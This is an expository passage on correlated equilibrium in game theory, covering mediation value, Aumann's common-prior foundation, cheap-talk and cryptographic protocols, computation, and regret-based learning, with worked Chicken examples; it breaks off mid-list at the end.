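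Forges and Ray cite work by Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta on two-person games, including some duopolies and public-good games, in which correlated equilibrium offers no gain over Nash but coarse correlation offers a substantial one. Coarse correlation doesn't help in the two-firm market above. Adding the two firms' conditions for accepting a device shows that total output must be 8 in every draw, so each firm still earns 16. Coarse correlation has since become important in the study of learning, and experimenters have tested whether people accept such devices.

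### How much advisors can add or destroy

Ashlagi and colleagues measure the benefit of an advisor by dividing the highest social welfare in any correlated equilibrium by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. They call this ratio the mediation value. For the Chicken game with payoffs of 6, 7, 2 and 0, it is 5¼ ÷ 4⅔, or 9/8.

The ratio depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff in Chicken changes nobody's behaviour but shrinks the ratio from 1.125 to about 1.006. Ashlagi and colleagues require all payoffs to be non-negative, which keeps the ratio meaningful but doesn't remove this dependence. They also measure the advisor's benefit against the best Nash equilibrium, so the benefit is larger for players who would otherwise have reached a worse one.

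With two players and two actions each, the mediation value never exceeds 4/3. In one version of Chicken, each player gets x − 1 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one drives on, that player gets x and the other gets 1. Rudov and colleagues use a variant with x = 4. In the mixed equilibrium every cell has probability 1/4, and the best device removes the crash and gives each other cell 1/3. Welfare per player is then 2x/3, against (x + 1)/2 in the best Nash equilibrium. The ratio is 16/15 when x is 4 and approaches 4/3 as x grows. The bound is 4/3 because removing a cell of probability 1/4 scales up the others by 4/3, and when the mixed equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium, the cell worth removing never has probability above 1/4.

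An advisor can also do harm in the same game. If the device recommends each lopsided outcome and the crash with probability 1/3, the drivers still obey, and welfare is (x + 1)/3. The worst Nash equilibrium gives x/2, so for large x the advisor lowers welfare by almost a third. *The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) proves that 2/3 is the lowest possible ratio of welfare in the worst correlated equilibrium to welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, for two-by-two games with non-negative payoffs. The paper studies this ratio because real mediators may be inept or self-interested.

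The loss is smaller in the original Chicken game. The worst device, which leads to a crash in one meeting out of five, still gives each driver 3.6, or 80% of the 4.5 that the two drivers average in a lopsided equilibrium.

Both limits vanish in slightly larger games. Ashlagi and colleagues give this three-player example, in which Player 1 chooses the row, Player 2 chooses left or right, and Player 3 chooses A or B:

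| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium, Player 2 plays left, Player 3 plays A and everyone gets nothing. Now suppose Players 2 and 3 share a coin toss that Player 1 cannot see. On heads they play right and A, and on tails they play left and B, while Player 1 picks a row by tossing a separate coin. Nobody gains by deviating, and the players' average payoffs are 3, 1 and ¼. This works only if the shared toss stays hidden from Player 1. After seeing heads, Player 1 would choose top, and Player 3 would then switch to B. After seeing tails, Player 1 would choose bottom, and Player 2 would then switch to right.

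Private advice can raise the players' total payoff by an unlimited factor even with two players, if one of them has a third action. Ashlagi and colleagues show this with a family of games. In one of them, a single cell pays Row 2,500. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, Column plays the prize column only once in 2,501 rounds. If Column played it more often, Row would go after the prize every time, and Column would then prefer another column. Row goes after the prize only once in a hundred rounds, so it adds about 0.01 points to Row's average. An advisor can send Row after the prize in one round out of fifty and have Column play the prize column in half of those rounds, which adds 25 points. Bradonjić and colleagues show that the harm from bad advice is also unlimited in larger games, where it can destroy almost all the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium.

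An advisor who could enforce outcomes might do far better still. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma two silent suspects each got 100, a lone informer got 101 and the other suspect 0, and two informers got 1 each. Enforcement could get each suspect 100, but advice could get them only 1 each, because each does better by informing whatever the other does.

The mediation value can be smaller in games with more structure. In simple congestion games, each player picks a facility, such as a road, and the payoff depends only on how many others pick it. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that with two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly as more players choose them, the mediation value is at most about 1.618 for any number of players. The highest value they found in an example is 9/8.

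## Does it take a real advisor?

Players may manage without a trusted advisor to draw the advice and keep it secret. Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players behave as if they had an advisor, because the private information they already hold can serve the same purpose. Other theorists designed conversations in which players produce private recommendations for one another.

### Private information in place of advice

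Bayesian decision theory, as the statistician Leonard Savage formulated it in 1954, describes people who attach a probability to everything they are unsure of and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Game theorists had mostly not applied it to other players' choices, using an equilibrium concept for those instead. Aumann did apply it, so Row can attach a probability to Column's choice just as Row can to rain. His model reuses the states of the world and the partitions of his 1974 definition, but each state now also describes every player's action. Players always know their own action. They all start from the same probability distribution over the states, called a common prior, so their probabilities can later differ only because they have learned different things.

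A player is rational in a state if their action there has the highest expected payoff given what they know. Aumann proved that if every player is rational in every state, the distribution of the players' actions is a correlated equilibrium. This condition amounts to common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players know that all are rational, all know that all know it, and so on.

The proof uses the same averaging that shows why plain recommendations are enough. Suppose Row yields after hearing either of two rumours about Column. After the first, Row thinks Column will yield with probability 0.5, and after the second with probability 0.6. A rational Row would drive on if either probability were above 2/3, so both are at most 2/3, and so is their average, weighted by the prior. That is the obedience constraint for "yield", and the other constraints follow in the same way. Because both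 drivers' averages come from the same prior, a single table of probabilities satisfies all the constraints. Without a common prior, Row's constraints would hold for Row's probabilities and Column's for Column's, and there might be no table that satisfies both.

The converse is immediate, because an advisor's recommendations are a kind of private information. Aumann called the theorem "embarrassingly easy to prove" once the model is in place. It assumes less than the usual arguments for Nash equilibrium, which require each player to know the others' strategies. Under Aumann's theorem, players can be quite wrong about each other on any given occasion.

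In this account, each player picks an action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. Nobody needs to toss a coin, and Aumann found it hard to believe that serious people would settle important decisions that way. Players' actions can also be correlated without any contact between them. In one of Aumann's examples, one player knows that the other two went to the same business school but not what it teaches. That player expects them to act alike but can't guess how, even though the two may be deciding separately.

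### Must rational players share a prior?

Aumann said the common prior was the only part of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. He defended it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. People can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what their own tastes should be, and they criticise one another for wishful thinking. He thought that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

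He also showed how little remains without the assumption. In the following zero-sum game, the numbers are Row's payoffs, and Column gets the negative of each:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees Row at least 1, and left prevents Row from getting more, so the only correlated equilibrium is top and left. Suppose each player receives a private signal that points Row to middle or bottom and Column to centre or right, each half the time. Row thinks the signals lead to one of the two cells worth 9 with probability 2/3, while Column thinks they lead to one of the two cells worth −9 with probability 2/3. Row then expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 from following the signal and only 2 from top, so Row follows it. Column also expects 3 from following the signal and only 2 from left, so both players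 expect to win even though the game is zero-sum.

Aumann called such an arrangement a subjective correlated equilibrium. If no action in a two-person game is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative, and sometimes worse), there is a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is arbitrarily close to the highest payoff in that player's table. In Chicken, for example, both drivers could expect nearly 7.

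In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul objected to the common prior itself and distinguished two ways to understand it. The prior may describe what the players believed before their private information arrived. Bayesian theory doesn't require those beliefs to agree, and each player would also have needed beliefs about their own future choices. Alternatively, there was no earlier time, and the states only record what each player now believes about the others' choices, the others' beliefs, and so on. The prior is then an artefact of the notation, and it is unclear what it would mean for players to share one.

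Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage may be purely hypothetical, like the situations that many axioms describe. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) sets out his reply. Aumann proved that players have a common prior if they have the same probabilities whenever they have the same information, and update by Bayes' rule when they learn something new. Hédoin objects that the first condition is already the common prior assumption in other words, and this seems right. The reply clarifies what the assumption amounts to, but gives no reason to accept it if you think that well-informed people can simply disagree.

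Hédoin adds that the right probability for Column's choice depends on what Column believes about Row. A lottery is different because its odds don't depend on what anyone thinks, so two people may agree on them. Even if there were a rational rule for setting priors, Row should use it only if Row expects Column to use it too.

Other theorists studied what the assumption implies about players' current beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answered Gul's kind of doubt by characterising versions of a common prior that need no earlier stage. Lipman (2003) found that the assumption is very hard to test. If we ask Row what Column will do, what Column thinks Row will do, and so on for any finite number of steps, a common prior restricts the answers only by requiring the players to agree on what is possible. Brandenburger,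 Dekel and Geanakoplos showed that any behaviour explained by different priors can also be explained by a shared prior and mistakes in processing information, and vice versa.

### What common knowledge of rationality gives by itself

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, worked out what follows if players commonly know that all are rational but need not share a prior. Their procedure deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' actions, then repeats this with the remaining actions until no more can be deleted. The surviving actions are called correlated rationalizable because a player may think the others' choices are linked. Brandenburger and Dekel proved that these are the actions players can take in an a posteriori equilibrium, a slightly stricter form of Aumann's subjective correlated equilibrium.

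Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic game theory*, explain why an equilibrium concept can match a procedure that lets players be wrong about each other. Any mistaken belief about what another player will do can be rewritten as a mistaken belief about a signal and a correct belief about how that player responds to it.

In Chicken, the procedure deletes nothing. Driving on is a best response for a driver who is sure the other will yield, and both drivers can be sure of this at once. Two rational drivers, each certain of the other's rationality, may therefore crash every time they meet. The common prior rules this out, because in any correlated equilibrium of this game the drivers crash in at most one meeting in five.

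### Probabilities for one's own choice

Each state in Aumann's model includes every player's action, so the prior gives Row's own choice a probability, even though Row is free to choose. Aumann explained that the model takes the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose. Row's choice is included in the states because Column is uncertain about it. Row learns about Column from the information that led to the choice, and noticing the choice itself adds nothing.

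A variation on Chicken shows why this point matters. Suppose each driver believes that the other yields with probability 2/3, whatever they themselves do. Both are then indifferent between yielding and driving on, so either action is rational. Now take a prior in which both yield with probability 2/3 and both drive on with probability 1/3. Each driver's belief matches the overall probability that the other yields, but the prior is not a correlated equilibrium, because anyone who drives on is certain to crash. The drivers average 4 under this prior, although each expects 14/3.

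Aumann's model excludes this case because Row's information includes Row's own action. Under this prior, if Row drives on, Row must expect a crash, which makes driving on irrational. Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer to describe players only by their beliefs about others, since an outsider could in principle discover those beliefs. They therefore have to add a condition called "Aumann independence" (AI), which requires that a player's own choice carry no information about the others beyond what the player already believed. With that condition, the two drivers' choices in the example become independent, which gives the mixed Nash equilibrium. They connect the condition to free will, since players who choose freely can learn nothing from their own choice.

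Guarino and Tsakas (2021), in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, restated the condition in terms of bets. They considered bets on the players' choices whose value no player can change by acting differently. When the players have a common prior, at least one common prior meets the condition if and only if there is no such bet that they would all accept.

### Betting against the players

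An argument about betting can also replace the assumption of a common prior. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) extended the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti's argument that a rational person should not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. They imagined an outside observer who knows the payoff table but nothing about the players' beliefs.

Nau and McCardle treat payoffs as money and assume that a player who picks one action over another will back that preference with a small side bet. The observer pays the player whatever the chosen action earned and receives what the other action would have earned. The observer fixes the stakes for each action in advance, perhaps in sealed envelopes. An outcome is jointly coherent if the observer cannot find stakes that win money at that outcome without risking a loss at another.

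The following game, from the economist Douglas Bernheim, shows the bets at work:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Every action here is rationalizable. Row would play top expecting right, Column would play right expecting bottom, Row would play bottom expecting left, and Column would play left expecting top. Each belief in this circle is reasonable if the next one is. But the only correlated equilibrium is for Row to play middle and Column to play centre.

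The observer sets a stake of 1 on each bet against top, bottom, left and right, and none on middle or centre. Suppose the players choose top and left. Row earned 0 but would have earned 5 from middle and 7 from bottom, so Row pays the observer 12. Column earned 7 but would have earned 5 from centre and 0 from right, so the observer pays Column 9 and keeps 3. The observer also keeps 3 in the other three corner outcomes. If only one player chooses an outer action, the observer wins 1, and if the players choose middle and centre, nobody pays anything.

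Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. The proof uses linear programming duality, which implies that either the observer's stakes or a distribution satisfying the obedience constraints exists, but not both. They also proved that the observer can't win in every outcome, which implies that a correlated equilibrium exists. Whatever the stakes, each player can randomise so that, on average, they give up exactly as much of each action's payoff as they receive, and so expect to break even.

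The argument has a gap where it moves from individuals to the group. The observer is sure to win from the two players together, but Row, who plays top expecting Column to play right, also expects to collect 9 from the bets. Row might not care that Column would lose 12. Nau and McCardle propose extending the individual standard to rule out group losses, but a player confident of outguessing the other could reject that extension.

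The basic result also concerns only which single outcomes can occur, not how often they happen. Even a crash in Chicken is jointly coherent, since the mixed equilibrium gives it probability 1/9. The result becomes stronger if players commit to plans that tie their actions to outside events. The plans then leave the observer no bets that win in every state if and only if a single prior makes them a correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle conclude that the common prior, which Aumann had to assume, can be derived from the condition that players avoid sure losses.

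### Conditions on the advice itself

Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, reached the concept without any assumption about what players know of one another. Brandl considers rules that assign to every game a set of acceptable correlation devices, and asks which rules satisfy these conditions:

- The devices never recommend an action that another action strictly dominates.
- A device that is acceptable in two games with the same actions is also acceptable in any game whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs. This covers players who don't know which of the two games they are playing.
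- If a player gains an exact copy of an existing action, a device may split its recommendations between the two copies in a fixed ratio, and nothing else changes.
- Every game has at least one acceptable device, any mixture of acceptable devices is acceptable, and the set responds continuously to the payoffs.

Correlated equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions. Nash equilibrium fails only because a mixture of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, a coin toss between the two lopsided outcomes is not one.

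The fixed ratio in the third condition keeps the advisor from leaking one player's advice to the other through the choice between identical actions. Suppose Row can yield by braking or by turning, with the same payoffs either way. An advisor who wants Row to yield can pick between the two at random. But if the advisor recommends braking when Column will yield and turning when Column will drive on, Row can tell from "brake" that Column will yield, and will drive on instead. Brandl shows that if any split between copies is allowed, and devices need only recommend dominant actions where they exist, the result is coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must accept the device before they hear its advice.

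These axioms are a reason to choose correlated equilibrium over other concepts once some source of correlation exists. They don't explain where the correlation comes from, and neither does Aumann's theorem, since players' private information may be of little use. If Row and Column had no information about each other, for example, they would be back at a Nash equilibrium.

### Social conventions as advisors

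Some philosophers and social scientists think a society supplies the missing signals. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's *Convention as Correlated Equilibrium* (1995) builds on David Lewis's theory of conventions and describes a convention as a correlated equilibrium in which people tie their actions to events they all observe. For instance, drivers at a crossing may let whoever arrived first go first. The economist Herbert Gintis compared a social norm to a choreographer who observes some random event and tells everyone what to do. Hédoin notes that Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks also used the idea to try to settle whether institutions are rules or equilibria.

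This explains well how people avoid crashes, but drivers do less well this way than they could with a private advisor. An event that everyone observes is a public signal, so the drivers can only reach averages of Nash payoffs. To reach 5, each driver would have to learn something from the convention that the other does not.

Hédoin, who has endorsed Gintis's approach elsewhere, questions its foundation. Gintis holds that common priors "are the product of common culture". If so, a theory of rationality alone cannot supply them, and Aumann's theorem no longer shows that conventions follow from Bayesian reasoning. It is also unclear how people would come to agree on detailed probabilities just by knowing that they belong to the same community. And some scholars doubt that many events in social life are truly common knowledge.

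### Private advice from conversation

Players with no advisor and no useful convention can still talk. Economists call talk cheap if it doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. Two drivers can use cheap talk to simulate a public coin toss. They name heads or tails at the same time, and Row drives on if the calls match, while Column drives on if they don't. If either driver picks heads or tails with equal probability, the toss is fair whatever the other does.

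Two players who both know the game fully can't achieve more by plain talk than they could with a public signal. Row could draw a cell from the equal-thirds table and tell Column which action to take, but the device fails because Row would then know both halves of the advice. Longer conversations don't help, because both players hear every word, which makes the whole conversation a public signal. Each player may still be hiding some private coin tosses, but Row can't use Row's own tosses to learn more about Column's than the conversation has told them both. Their final choices are therefore independent given the conversation, so they can only average Nash payoffs.

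Larger groups can do better because some players can talk without others hearing. Imre Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can generate any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. In a simplified case, two helpers assist Row and Column, who want the equal-thirds device, which makes it equally likely that both yield, only Row yields, or only Column yields.

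1. The helpers privately agree on a random order for the three outcomes.
2. Each helper tells Row the list of Row's actions in that order, such as "yield, drive on, yield". Each also tells Column the matching list for Column, such as "drive on, yield, yield".
3. The drivers, out of the helpers' hearing, pick a random position in the list. Each names a number from one to three at the same moment, and they combine the two numbers.
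4. Both drivers take the action at that position.

If the drivers pick the first position, Row yields and Column drives on. Row can tell that Column would have yielded at the second position, but can't tell whether Column's "drive on" is at the first or the third. Row therefore thinks Column will yield with probability 1/2, the same as if an advisor had told Row to yield. The helpers know the order but not which position the drivers picked, so they don't know the result.

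The second helper makes it possible to catch lies. A driver who gets two different lists knows something is wrong and can call for the recorded messages, which show who cheated. The others then hold the cheat to the lowest payoff they can impose. In Bárány's full construction, all the players also choose actions of their own. The protocol protects against only one cheat at a time, so a helper and a driver who collude can defeat it.

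With three players, there is only one helper, so a driver cannot compare messages from two. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in *Correlation without Mediation* (1998) that random checks can replace a second helper. In our example, the helper could send a hundred pairs of lists. The drivers would choose one pair at random to use and inspect the records of the other ninety-nine. A helper who falsified one pair would have a 1% chance of escaping notice. Ben-Porath's result covers equilibria in which the others can punish a cheat by switching to a Nash equilibrium that gives the cheat a lower payoff. In Chicken they can, since each driver gets only 2 in one of the lopsided equilibria. Dino Gerardi showed in 2004 that groups of five or more players need neither records nor punishments, because players can trust what the majority tells them.

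### Cryptography for two players

Two players who meet in person could use sealed envelopes. They write each of the three outcomes on a pair of cards, one for each driver, and seal every card in its own envelope. Then they shuffle the pairs and draw one, and each player opens only their own envelope. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin found a way to do this by exchanging messages alone. The players use a form of encryption that lets someone without the key add a number to an encrypted message and disguise where it came from.

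1. Row shuffles the three outcomes, encrypts both drivers' actions in each, and sends the list to Column. Only Row has the key.
2. Column picks a position at random and takes the two encrypted actions there. Column disguises both so that Row can't recognise the position, adds a secret random number to Column's own action, and sends them back.
3. Row decrypts both. The first is Row's action. The second looks like a random number, because Row doesn't know what Column added.
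4. Row sends the second number to Column, who subtracts the secret number and learns Column's action.

Row knows the shuffle and Column knows the position, but neither knows both, so neither can work out the whole outcome, as with Bárány's helpers. Each also has to prove that they followed the steps. Row, for example, has to prove that the encrypted list contains the three agreed outcomes. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the other party that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

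This doesn't contradict the limit on plain talk, because that limit applies to players with unlimited computing power. Such a player could break the encryption and read the shuffled list. Dodis and colleagues assume that players have limited computing power and can't solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption. They also accept a slightly weaker equilibrium, in which a player might gain from cheating, but only negligibly.

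Row learns the advice before Column does, and might break off if it is unwelcome. Dodis and colleagues have Column respond by limiting Row to the lowest payoff that Column can enforce. Row then never gains by breaking off, because following any recommendation in a correlated equilibrium earns at least that much on average. In Chicken, Column would drive on and Row could get at most 2, compared with an expected 4 after "yield" and 7 after "drive on". Column would willingly carry out this threat, since it leads to Column's favourite equilibrium.

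In other games, the punishment may hurt the player who imposes it, so the other player may not believe the threat. Pavel Hubáček, Jesper Buus Nielsen and Alon Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (2013) that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the advisor without relying on such empty threats.

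## How are correlated equilibria computed and learned?

An advisor can recommend a correlated equilibrium only after someone has found one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain's remark about equilibria in general, "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market," and add that an equilibrium nobody can compute is implausible as a model of behaviour. Finding a correlated equilibrium is easy with two players and a payoff table of moderate size. It becomes harder as the number of players or strategies grows, although players can sometimes get close to one just by reacting to past play.

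### The linear programme

Suppose two players have N actions each. The unknowns are the probabilities of the N² cells. Each player has N(N − 1) obedience constraints, one for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative, for a total of 2N(N − 1). The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to one. Chicken has 4 unknowns and 4 obedience constraints, and a game with 100 actions per player has 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 obedience constraints.

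The advisor can maximise any weighted sum of the probabilities subject to these constraints. Weighting each cell by its total payoff gives the equilibrium with the highest social welfare, and giving the crash a weight of −1 and every other cell a weight of 0 gives the one with the lowest probability of a crash. Standard algorithms solve such programmes in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the table.

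Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder because the players must choose independently. Each cell's probability is therefore a row probability times a column probability, and multiplying these unknowns makes the constraints nonlinear. In 2006 computer scientists proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, because a path through an enormous network must end somewhere, but following it can take exponentially long. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

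### An existence proof without a fixed point

Nash's theorem implies that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, but its proof uses a fixed-point theorem, a more advanced tool than a set defined by linear inequalities should need. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* uses linear duality instead, and extends the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

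Their proof sets up a zero-sum game between an advisor and a challenger. The advisor picks a distribution over the cells. The challenger names a player, a recommendation and an alternative action, such as "Row, on hearing 'yield', should drive on", and wins the amount that player would gain on average by switching. A distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no challenge to it wins a positive amount.

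By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, which follows from linear programming duality, the advisor has such a distribution if, for every random mixture of challenges, some reply holds the challenger's expected payoff to zero. This makes the task much easier, because the advisor can see the challenger's mixture before replying.

To construct the reply, treat the challenger's probabilities as rates at which players switch between actions. Suppose that in Chicken the challenger names these changes:

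- Row from "yield" to driving on, with probability 0.3;
- Row from "drive on" to yielding, with probability 0.2;
- Column from "yield" to driving on, with probability 0.1;
- Column from "drive on" to yielding, with probability 0.4.

The advisor has Row yield with probability 2/5. The switches away from yielding then have total weight 2/5 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the switches towards it have total weight 3/5 × 0.2 = 0.12, so Row's overall mixture stays the same. Because the advisor draws Column's action independently, Row's average payoff depends only on Row's own mixture, and Row gains nothing by switching. For the same reason, the advisor has Column yield with probability 4/5.

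Balanced probabilities like these exist for any switching rates. They are the steady state of a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states at fixed rates, and can be found by solving linear equations. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out that the reply does not depend on the payoffs. The reply changes with the challenger's mixture, so it is not itself the equilibrium.

The coarse version is even simpler because the challenger names only a player and a fixed action. *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) shows that the advisor can reply by having each player take each action in proportion to how often the challenger names it for that player.

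### Many players

Thirty drivers with two actions each have over a billion possible combinations of actions but only 60 obedience constraints. A full payoff table would be impractical to write out, but many games can be described without one. A traffic game, for example, can be described by listing the roads and how the delay on each rises with the number of drivers. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden asked whether an algorithm can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of such a description.

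Their method turns the existence proof into a calculation. The advisor's distribution has over a billion entries, but a mixture of challenges has only 60. The proof guarantees that no mixture of challenges wins against every distribution. They search for one anyway, and call the method "ellipsoid against hope":

1. Enclose all the candidate mixtures in an ellipsoid and test the one at its centre.
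2. Compute the steady-state reply that holds this mixture to zero.
3. The same reply also defeats every mixture on one side of the centre, so discard those and draw a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.
4. Stop when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a winning mixture.

Every possible mixture of challenges now loses to at least one of the replies. Some weighted average of the replies is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear programme with one unknown per reply finds the weights. To use this equilibrium, the advisor picks a reply at random according to the weights, keeps the choice secret, and draws each player's action independently from that reply.

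The method works if a computer can quickly calculate a player's expected payoff when everyone randomises independently. On a road network, this requires only the probability of each possible number of other drivers on each road, which the computer can calculate by adding one driver at a time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that many other families of games also meet this condition, including those in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Later researchers found that the algorithm can fail to find an exact equilibrium, and *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2013) gives a variant that always finds one.

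Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in most of the families of games they studied, including congestion games, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The advisor's reply must now also exceed a target for total payoff, and finding a combination of actions that does so is NP-hard even when the challenger proposes no changes. The problem stays tractable when the players are interchangeable, because then only the number of players taking each action matters. For example, thirty interchangeable drivers with two actions can produce only 31 different counts.

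This limits what an advisor can promise to a large group. In Chicken, the average payoff per driver ranges from 3.6 to 5.25 across correlated equilibria, so a method that finds an arbitrary equilibrium might find one with a low payoff.

Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, simulated an air traffic coordinator who has four minutes to recommend which aircraft five airlines should release from their gates. Their linear programme includes a safety margin because the coordinator doesn't know the airlines' costs exactly. Solving it took more than four minutes once there were nine aircraft. A shortcut that considers only averages of pure Nash equilibria stayed well within the limit at fourteen. Its delays were less costly than those from releasing aircraft first come, first served, but more costly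 than those from the full programme. A public signal could produce the same averages, so the shortcut gives up the additional outcomes that private advice makes possible. In Chicken it would give each driver 4½.

### Learning from regret

Drivers can learn from past encounters instead of solving a linear programme. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proposed a rule called regret matching for players who meet repeatedly. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done so far.

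Suppose Row played r in the last round. After t rounds, Row's regret for not having played r′ instead is

R(r, r′) = (1/t) × Σ [u(r′, c) − u(r, c)], summing over the past rounds in which Row played r,

or zero if this number is negative. Here c is Column's action in each of those rounds. In the next round Row switches to r′ with probability R(r, r′)/μ and otherwise repeats r. The constant μ is large enough that Row always has some chance of repeating r.

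In Chicken, a driver who drove on into a crash would have gained 2 by yielding, and one who drove on while the other yielded would have lost 1 by yielding. A driver who yielded would have gained 1 by driving on if the other also yielded, and lost 2 if the other drove on. Regret therefore never exceeds 2, and μ = 4 will do. Here are three possible rounds that start with a crash:

| Round | Row | Column | Row's regret | Column's regret | Row switches next | Column switches next |
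|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives on | drives on | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | yields | drives on | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | yields | drives on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 2, Column's average regret for driving on is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2, because yielding would have gained 2 in the first round and lost 1 in the second. After round 3 it is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. Neither driver switches again, so play stays at a lopsided equilibrium. After a crash in round 1, the probability that play has settled into one of the two lopsided equilibria by round 3 is 7/16.

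If both drivers had instead yielded in round 2, each would have had a regret of 1/2 for not driving on, and a 1/8 chance of driving on in round 3. If they both kept yielding, this chance would rise towards 1/4, so they could not keep getting 6 each for ever.

The chance of repeating an action matters because drivers who always switched when they had any regret could get stuck in a cycle. After a crash, both would yield, then both would drive on and crash again, and so on forever. No correlated equilibrium of Chicken puts all its probability on those two outcomes. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the same cycle in a coordination game.

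### What converges

The frequency of each cell is the number of times it has occurred divided by the number of rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows the rule, these frequencies converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. This means that for any margin ε, there is a round after which the frequencies always lie within ε of some correlated equilibrium. That equilibrium may change from round to round, so the frequencies need not settle on a single point.

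The players' behaviour in any one round need not look like an equilibrium either. If the frequencies of play entered the set of correlated equilibria and stayed there, no player would have any regret, so nobody would switch and the same cell would repeat forever. The frequencies must therefore either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium, as in the table, or keep leaving the set by smaller and smaller amounts.

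The players' choices become correlated without an advisor's signals because they all react to the same history, and Hart and Mas-Colell see this as a reason not to expect convergence to a Nash equilibrium. But nobody steers the process, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden know of no way to make such learning find the best equilibrium. In the rounds above, play settled at a lopsided equilibrium where the two drivers' payoffs average 4½, no more than a coin toss would give them.

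The result also depends on how the others behave. An opponent who knows that Row is using regret matching may be able to keep Row's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell prevent this with another procedure, in which Row treats the regrets as switching rates and plays their steady state, as the advisor does in the existence proof. Their paper *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts regret matching to players who know only their own actions and past payoffs. Such a player estimates what another action would have earned from the rounds in which they took it.

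### Two kinds of regret

A player's external regret is the average extra payoff they would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other players' actions fixed. Swap regret is the average extra payoff they would have earned by following the best replacement rule, which assigns a substitute to each action, such as "drive on wherever I yielded, and keep the rest". Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is one such rule.

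If all players' swap regrets vanish, the frequencies approach the correlated equilibria. Let z(r, c) be the fraction of rounds in which Row played r and Column played c. Replacing r with r′ throughout would have gained Row

Σ z(r, c) × [u(r′, c) − u(r, c)] per round, summing over all of Column's actions c.

The obedience constraint for r and r′ requires this sum to be at most zero when z is the advisor's distribution. Vanishing swap regret is therefore equivalent to approaching the set of correlated equilibria.

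To compute external regret, we sum these gains over all of Row's actions r before checking the sign. If external regret vanishes for every player, only the coarse condition must hold, that no player gains by deciding to ignore the device before hearing its advice. Suppose the players cycle through the three diagonal cells of Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game, which make up a coarse correlated equilibrium. Row then has no external regret, but would have gained 2 in every third round by replacing bottom with top, so Row's swap regret is 2/3 per round.

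### Turning one kind of learner into the other

External regret is easy to reduce. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, standard methods bring it below ε after roughly log N/ε² rounds. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour (2007) showed how to build a learner with low swap regret from N learners with low external regret, one for each action. The learner for "yield", for instance, works out what Row should do in place of yielding. Each round has three steps:

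1. Every learner proposes a mixture of actions.
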